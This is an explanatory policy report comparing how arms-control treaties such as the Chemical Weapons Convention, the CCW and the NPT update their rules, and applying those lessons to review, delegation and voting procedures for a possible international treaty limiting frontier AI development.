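The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. Its three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), so a toxic chemical missing from them is still illegal as a weapon.

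Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the treaty. An ordinary amendment passes at a special conference if a majority of all the parties vote for it and none vote against. Once every state that voted for the amendment has ratified it, it binds all the parties, including those that abstained.

Changes to the schedules, and to most other technical annexes, follow a simpler route:

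1. Any party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates its consequences.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council, where 41 states sit, recommends approval or rejection.
4. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any party objects, the question goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
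6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

An unopposed change can therefore take effect in about a year. No state can opt out, because every state accepted the procedure when it joined, much as NPT parties agreed in advance that a majority could extend their treaty. In 1999, for example, the parties used the procedure to ease the rules on sending tiny quantities of saxitoxin abroad for medical tests.

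The negotiators limited what they delegated. Outside the annex on chemicals, the simplified procedure covers only administrative or technical changes. It does not cover any changes to the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice visit to a site in another. These inspections provide access similar to what the Additional Protocol added, and changes to their rules must go through the ordinary procedure, where a single state can veto them.

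### From Salisbury to the schedules

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agent (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, published the structures about a decade before the attack in Salisbury, but still no government proposed listing them.

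On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That summer, Dawn Sturgess died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. The dates below come mainly from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

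| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – |
| OPCW report confirms the chemical's identity | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two Novichok families | 16 October 2018 | 187 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council recommends approval | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
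| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| All the parties adopt the change | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Director-General notifies them | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Change enters into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The process took 826 days from the attack and 600 days from the proposal. The OPCW kept to its deadlines, and the Council finished on the ninetieth day. The longest waits came before any government made a proposal and after Russia objected. Without an objection, the Council's recommendation would have become final in mid-April 2019, more than seven months before the parties adopted it.

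Russia had submitted its own proposal on 29 November 2018, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). It covered five groups of chemicals, including some Novichoks and a different class of nerve agent, the carbamates, which the United States had studied during the Cold War. Many Council members accepted the first four groups but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council voted on the proposal in February 2019 and did not adopt it. Burundi objected to that result on the same day that Russia objected to the result on the other proposal, as CBW Events reports, so both proposals went to the annual conference.

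Russia then suggested merging the two texts, but the three Western sponsors refused because they wanted separate decisions. Russia dropped the fifth group in September, after the OPCW's staff had concluded that it did not qualify. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus with one fall of the gavel, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

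Russia's objection gave Russia time to bargain, but it could not block the change because two-thirds of the voting states could have overruled it. That probably made compromise easier on both sides. Russia could not hope to keep the Novichoks off the list, and the sponsors had little to lose by accepting the four remaining groups. At an NPT conference, the same objection would have blocked the text.

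### What the listing changed

The general ban already made it illegal to use Novichoks before they were listed. Because they are now listed, governments must also declare facilities that make or hold them, report planned work each year, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

Governments also do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. A month after the accusation over Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before June 2020.

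They also warned in April 2020 that another Novichok family remained off the list. That August, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In October the OPCW confirmed that the poison was a nerve agent related to the new entries but not itself listed. A chemist can always alter a molecule to make an agent that isn't on the list, so the general ban remains essential. The BWC has a general ban of this kind but no list or inspectors.

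### Two failed conferences and an organisation that kept working

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own review conferences every five years. The 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed substantive report, largely because of disputes over chemical attacks in Syria and over Russia's conduct. The next is due in 2028.

The organisation kept working despite the failures. Russia submitted its list of chemicals the day before the 2018 conference closed, and the Council recommended the Western proposal about six weeks later. In July 2023, two months after the next failed conference, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that parties to the Convention had declared (Costanzi, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, 2023). In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial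 bombs left over from Syria's undeclared programme (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

The OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board. In 2018 the Director-General asked it to collect published information on new nerve agents, without having to wait for a review conference. The board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, which supported the case for adding them to Schedule 1.

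The parties also took decisions that a consensus rule would have blocked. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. In June 2018 Britain and its allies took the issue to a special session of all the OPCW's member states, which voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself.

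The new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. According to HSToday, the Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved. In April 2021 the parties voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. They had restored those rights by October 2026, after the Assad government fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

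The OPCW could absorb two failed conferences because its staff and governing bodies, like the IAEA's, have continuing powers of their own.

### Money, votes and refusals

Governments can weaken permanent bodies by paying late. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that members still owed about €20 million of that year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that she asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. A state that has lost every vote can do similar damage by withholding its contribution, though most late payers probably have more ordinary reasons.

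Majority votes let an organisation act without consensus, but they also leave resentment and give the losing side less reason to cooperate. On the day the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention applauded the Novichok listing, they failed to agree on the 2020 budget. Russia and China objected, and the United States accused them of trying to obstruct the attribution work and called for a recorded vote. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time.

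The argument is now about Ukraine. In November 2026 Britain asked the parties to support an OPCW investigation to identify who had used toxic chemicals there (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). In its own report, Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using riot-control agents on the battlefield. The Convention prohibits the use of these agents as a method of warfare.

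No vote can force a state to admit inspectors. Syria under Assad refused to admit the attribution team, so the team had to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that all its field inspections in Iran ended in February 2026, the month the United States and Israel resumed their attacks.

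That June the IAEA Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). Iran had still not readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites by 19 November, when four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Unlike a review conference, the Board could establish without Iran's consent that the country was defying its obligations, but neither body could make Iran comply.

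Some questions are also too political to hand to technical staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some toxic chemicals for "law enforcement", a term that negotiators left vague to reach agreement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a Moscow theatre siege by pumping in an anaesthetic aerosol, which killed more than 120 hostages. The Scientific Advisory Board reported the next year that scientists were unlikely to find a compound of this type with a sufficient margin of safety.

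That advice did not settle what "law enforcement" means. Australia, Switzerland and the United States spent years seeking support for a statement that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement. The parties adopted one in December 2021, but by a vote rather than by consensus. Under the reasoning in the whaling case, a reading adopted over objections is weak evidence of what all the parties agreed, so the vote gave the OPCW a policy but did not end the legal dispute.

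### Speed and authority compared

The Novichok listing took less than two years from proposal to entry into force, while governments are still adopting the Additional Protocol almost three decades after the Board approved it. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the chemical procedure, because the 2019 change added chemicals to a list under duties that governments had already accepted, whereas the protocol gave inspectors new access. OPCW members would probably also need an ordinary amendment or separate agreements if they wanted a comparable increase in access.

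| Change | Who proposes | Who decides | Can one state block it? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Additional Protocol | IAEA staff and Board members | IAEA Board, by majority if necessary | No | About six years after the discoveries in Iraq |
| A protocol for one state | That state and the IAEA | The Board, then the state | Yes, but only for itself | 80 days for Australia; over 20 years and unfinished for Algeria at the end of 2024 |
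| Change to the chemical schedules | Any party | The Council's recommendation stands if nobody objects; otherwise all the parties decide, by two-thirds if necessary | No, but it can cause delay | 600 days for the Novichoks |
| Ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | A majority of all the parties, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour | Yes, by voting against | No amendment adopted |
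| OPCW power to identify attackers | Britain and its allies | All the parties, by two-thirds of those voting | No | A two-day special session |
| Agreed text at an NPT or BWC review conference | Any party | All the parties, by consensus in practice | Yes | One opportunity about every five years |

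## Review bodies that already deal with AI

The OPCW can add a chemical to its lists over one government's objection. No organisation has comparable power over weapons that use artificial intelligence. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision. In November 2026 a CCW review conference gave its expert group two more years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

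### Weapons that select their own targets

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person decides when it fires. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

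The laws of war already require anyone who uses these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether these general duties are enough. For example, the law protects a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight, but Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, reports fears that a machine might not recognise such a soldier in time.

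The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Its specific rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Parties can therefore regulate a new weapon without reopening the existing rules, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, but they have to agree on the new protocol first. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, notes that supporters of a ban on cluster munitions concluded one outside the CCW in 2008.

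### From informal meetings to an agreed text

CCW parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then set up a formal group of government experts, open to all parties.

The next review conference, in December 2021, made little progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the conference's decision a missed opportunity.

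In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could agree to the task. BWC parties had used similarly cautious wording in 1994 to start talks on verification.

The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a single draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising. Delegates accepted passages provisionally, as in the BWC Working Group, and adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

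In den Bosch presented the report to the conference's preparatory committee the following week. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, something governments had long failed to settle. A December 2025 draft from the group, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), had described them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The final report also calls for control and human judgement to ensure that users comply with the law, and for measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

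Delegates reached consensus partly by removing text. Brazil complained that the last version no longer mentioned the need for reliable and predictable weapons or for a traceable record of their use, although every earlier version had. These were serious losses, because a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack would be lawful. Brazil also thought the prohibitions had become weaker. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

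The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". That reservation makes it hard to argue that governments have agreed on what existing law requires. The elements are mainly useful as a starting point for negotiators.

### What governments wanted next

At the preparatory committee, Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how to keep them under human control. It also called talks in any other forum counterproductive.

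The United States praised the report but wanted several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that governments voluntarily describe how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, which would give other states useful information whatever the final text said.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Austria had already argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

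The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations on a new protocol to begin in November. It warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons were already in use and spreading fast.

| | Preferred result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions, and more discussion in the expert group | No deadline |
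| United States | A non-binding instrument | Five years |
| The seven states | Negotiated rules, which several of them wanted in a binding protocol | Negotiations to start at once |
| Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | One year |
| What the conference agreed | An instrument whose legal form remains open | Two years |

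Singapore raised the strongest practical objection to a quick treaty, that it would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Campaigners answered that delay would also do harm. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other groups, urged governments to act before armies came to depend on the weapons. Both points are sound, but waiting for the most advanced states to join would let the governments with the most reason to delay decide the timing.

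Supporters of a treaty also cited a vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October. A resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

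The vote shows very wide support for negotiations, though somewhat fewer countries back a binding treaty. In August, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing by Stop Killer Robots, had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The 163 therefore probably included governments that would accept a voluntary text.

### A conference without an agenda

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. The parties could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the talks into private consultations, where they stayed for much of the week.

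Procedure had caused problems before. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's account. Its Ugandan president had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short. About 50 governments had signed a paper that month expressing deep concern about the treatment of observers (United Nations (2025)).

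Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. Keeping observers out also excluded governments that had not joined the CCW but might join a treaty on autonomous weapons. Egypt's delegation shouted at the meeting's president about the exclusion on the last day, according to Antena 3.

By Friday night most delegations were willing to accept a stronger text than the one they adopted. A draft seen by AFP would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mainly set out how existing law applies and left room to add rules later. An unnamed diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador and chair of the BWC Working Group, replied that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were hiding behind Russia (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime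 as Russia blocks consensus*).

Meyer's suspicion is plausible, since the United States had also been reluctant to accept a binding protocol. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also opposed binding rules. This seems at odds with France's statement in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but a government can support negotiations and still want a voluntary result. Diplomats involved in the talks did distinguish between Russia, which they accused of acting in bad faith, and the Americans, who looked for wording that everyone could accept.

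On 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni told reporters that the parties could also choose a non-binding text or a mixture of the two (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

In Geneva, they did not review how governments were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, because they never resolved one government's objection over who could attend. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). NPT parties had also agreed on future steps without an agreed review in 1995 and 2010, but they had at least debated how the treaty had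 been carried out.

### Is the new mandate worth having?

The mandate is a modest advance because the group, which previously had to collect elements, must now draft an instrument. Its two-year timetable is also much closer to the Red Cross's than to Washington's. But the group still works by consensus, so the governments that object to binding rules can refuse them again in 2028.

The CCW offers a way around part of this problem. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol at any time, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of parties (65 of the 128) agree. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots.

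Those 66 might not all support a conference that the major military powers opposed. South Africa, for example, wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW framework. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. So a majority could start negotiations, but an opponent could still claim the right to block the protocol at the end.

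The General Assembly is the clearer alternative, since it can set up negotiations that proceed by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. The United States and Russia would probably not join a treaty negotiated this way at first. Their absence would matter somewhat less than it does for the nuclear ban, because many countries can build autonomous weapons and some of them want binding rules. The treaty could limit what those countries make and sell, but not what the United States and Russia use.

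### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments faced a narrower question about AI at the NPT conference earlier in 2026. The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons and included a passage on reducing the risks of new technology, including interference with the systems that leaders use to communicate and give orders. The last draft, which the parties did not adopt, omitted both. It kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to the United Nations.

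A vote the previous December helps explain the change. The General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). France, Russia, Britain and the United States, four of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, voted against it.

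The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep people involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents also affirmed that humans should control that decision. The Assembly's demand was broader because it covered command and communications systems, which include early-warning sensors and data links as well as the order to fire. The nuclear-weapon states probably did not want other governments to set conditions for such systems. A sentence limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would have a better chance of being adopted at the 2031 conference.

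### Updating rules for civilian AI

Three newer arrangements have their own procedures for keeping up with AI, but all of them exclude military uses.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and did not have enough by the end of 2025.

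Article 23 lets the Conference of the Parties recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, a power that the NPT and the BWC do not expressly give their review conferences. The conference meets whenever necessary rather than every five years, and the Council must convene it if a majority of parties ask. Amending the convention is much harder, because the Council's Committee of Ministers has to approve the text and then every party has to accept it before it takes effect for anyone. The conference cannot act until the convention enters into force.

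The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legislation, not a treaty, and is much easier to update. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess the model for serious risks and report major incidents. Article 51 tells the European Commission to change that threshold when technology makes it necessary, through a "delegated act":

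1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a new figure.
2. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
3. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect.

If developers learned to build an equally capable model with half the computation, the Commission could halve the threshold, and the change could apply within months. A single member state could not block it, because an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission had not changed the threshold by the end of 2025. A change is less urgent because the Commission can also designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

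Like the procedure for chemical schedules, this one works because governments accepted it in advance and limited what it could change. The Commission can move the threshold, but it cannot use this power to add duties for developers. EU states had also already agreed to make laws together and to have a court enforce them, which most parties to a worldwide AI treaty would not have done.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other participants. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

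Neither body can change any rules, because no treaty gives them any to administer, and the Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. But the panel can report every year without waiting for governments to agree on its findings. BWC parties are still negotiating a comparable source of advice, although their treaty has been in force since 1975.

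## Designing review for an AI agreement

A treaty that limited AI development would go out of date much faster than the NPT or the BWC, because AI capabilities are advancing so quickly. METR, a US research non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would take. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the task length at which leading models succeed half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, applies a stricter standard of 80% success to METR's data and finds a doubling about every four months since late 2024.

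If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in the five years between review conferences, growing by a factor of about 33,000. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 380. If AI systems could complete one-hour tasks at the time of one conference, then by the next they could complete tasks of nearly ten working weeks at the slower rate, or about 16 working years at the faster one.

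| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 33,000 times | 380 times |
| Three years | 512 times | 35 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

These figures illustrate the mismatch in pace and are not a forecast. The result is very sensitive to the rate, and METR's 89-day doubling time would give a factor of more than a million over five years. AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. A system that can work for longer is also not necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slower rate, delegates would be reviewing rules written for very different systems.

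### What researchers have proposed

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it.

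Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how limits on frontier AI should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and asks when they should raise the cap. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable.

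These researchers disagree widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four give a figure. Those four would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Governments would probably need to correct whatever figure they chose.

### How often to meet, and what should trigger an early review

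Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, citing the NPT and BWC conferences as precedents, but add that the interval may need to be shorter. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposed treaty's parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. They also cite other researchers who think thresholds may need revising "every couple of months".

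Short intervals between reviews let governments respond to new evidence and make a failed meeting less damaging. Parties to an AI treaty with yearly reviews could try again in twelve months, whereas NPT parties have to wait five years.

However, governments need time to consult ministries and companies, and small delegations already struggle to keep up with the BWC Working Group. Firms that plan data centres years ahead want stable rules. Frequent meetings also do not guarantee decisions, as two decades of annual BWC meetings showed. These objections are strong against frequent renegotiation of the basic bargain, but weaker against frequent checks on whether a number still serves its purpose. A treaty could therefore provide for a political review every two or three years and a technical one several times a year.

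A sudden advance could come between even frequent reviews. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty could provide for an early review after such a discovery, after a serious accident, or when a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit.

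Governments may disagree about whether a trigger has occurred, and some people would have reason to manipulate it. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could deliberately cause AI incidents. A developer that wanted looser limits could hide an incident. It would therefore be safer for a trigger to lead to a meeting than to an automatic rule change. If one-third of the parties could also call a meeting, as under the nuclear ban treaty, a false alarm would waste only some diplomats' time.

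### What to fix in the treaty and what to delegate

The MIRI draft puts the agreement's purposes and institutions in its articles and lets the technical body adjust many of the details. These include the computing thresholds, the list of approved training methods, and the size above which inspectors must monitor a chip cluster, initially the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. In urgent cases, the Director-General could change some of these limits immediately for 30 days.

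The best argument for delegation is that nobody knows the right numbers yet. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses. Methods for testing models are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the prompts in a test can significantly change a model's score, and that AISI does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. A treaty that prescribed a particular test would probably commit its parties to a poor one.

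Fixed numerical limits have a good record in arms control because they leave little room for argument. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, an amount of explosive energy that does not change over time. A fixed limit on computation would also be clear, but it would offer less protection each year because developers can train increasingly capable models with the same computation.

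Governments may still refuse to let experts decide when AI has become safe enough to relax the limits. Finke considers giving an expert council this decision, but expects governments to see that as a loss of sovereignty. They may weigh mass unemployment against the danger of uncontrolled AI differently from the experts, or accept more risk. He therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, which would take effect only if the parties accepted them.

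Under the MIRI draft, states would delegate more than they do under the chemical treaty's procedure. The draft's technical body could change numerical limits and redefine which AI research is forbidden, and the Director-General could do so overnight in an emergency. Because every party would have to punish researchers who broke the ban, many parliaments would probably refuse to let an international official decide what counts as an offence, even for 30 days. They might accept a power to lower a computing threshold within agreed bounds, since this would affect a few large developers.

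Experts could also come to serve the industry they regulate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. The technical body would have to recruit from this group or depend on its advice. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. Disclosing interests and publishing reasons would help, but the body would also need to pay enough to keep independent specialists.

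A framework convention would delegate less. Governments would first agree on general duties and institutions, then add specific rules in protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) proposes this structure. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) also favours it, but warns that many framework conventions have been ineffective. It calls for the first text to include firm obligations on issues where states already agree.

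The Council of Europe's AI convention illustrates the danger of settling for general duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the convention is the only binding AI treaty and contains no obligations specific to general-purpose models. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles a strength, but expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

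Protocols are also too slow for routine updates, since governments have to negotiate and ratify each one. Finke points out that the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed governments to research and left binding cuts for later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would impose the limits at once and defer only the conditions for relaxing them.

### Who has to agree to a change

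One clear advantage of consensus for a treaty that restricts a profitable technology is that impatient governments cannot loosen the limits by outvoting the rest. The MIRI draft requires consensus only in its Executive Council. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's changes, and an amendment would take effect once both had agreed. Other parties could attend the review conferences and recommend amendments but would have no vote.

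This arrangement reduces the vetoes to two. Lewis (2026) supports the general idea in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, arguing that every additional participant makes agreement harder and that the United Nations is the wrong place to start. But the other parties would have to submit their chips to monitoring under rules that two rivals could rewrite. NPT parties without nuclear weapons have stronger rights, since they vote on amendments and can decline to ratify them. Scher and colleagues would allow the Council to add members, though each new member would bring another veto.

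Requiring consensus to update a treaty is also riskier for AI than for most weapons. The NPT's prohibitions stay equally strict if its parties fail to change them, but a computing threshold in an AI treaty would become more permissive as training methods improved. A government that wanted weaker limits would therefore only have to veto every update. Scher and colleagues are right that consensus guards against pressure to relax the rules, but under their draft, even an emergency reduction would lapse after 30 days if either Washington or Beijing refused to confirm it.

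A majority vote could overcome such a veto, as it can when OPCW members update the chemical schedules. The main objection is that a country with large data centres might leave or cheat after losing a vote. Finke thinks a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. A majority could also move the limits in either direction. For example, countries that buy AI services might vote to raise a threshold to get cheaper and more capable systems.

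Parties could save time by treating a technical change as approved unless a state objects, but they would have to decide what an objection does. If one objection defeats the change, the rule is close to consensus. If an objection exempts only the state that makes it, the procedure fails whenever that state is home to a leading developer, because the change would not bind it. Sending disputed changes to a vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, avoids both problems but keeps the risks of majority rule.

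One compromise would be to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the technical body could lower a threshold unless two-thirds of the parties objected, but raising it would require consensus. This would protect the treaty from commercial pressure, but a single government could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. States that expected large benefits from AI might refuse to join. They would be more likely to accept if the technical body could make exceptions for particular uses, as the MIRI draft allows for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

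Governments would also try to choose limits that hurt their rivals. Lewis recalls that, in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An agreed formula for updating the limits would give governments fewer chances to do this, although they would bargain hard over the formula.

### How long the agreement should last

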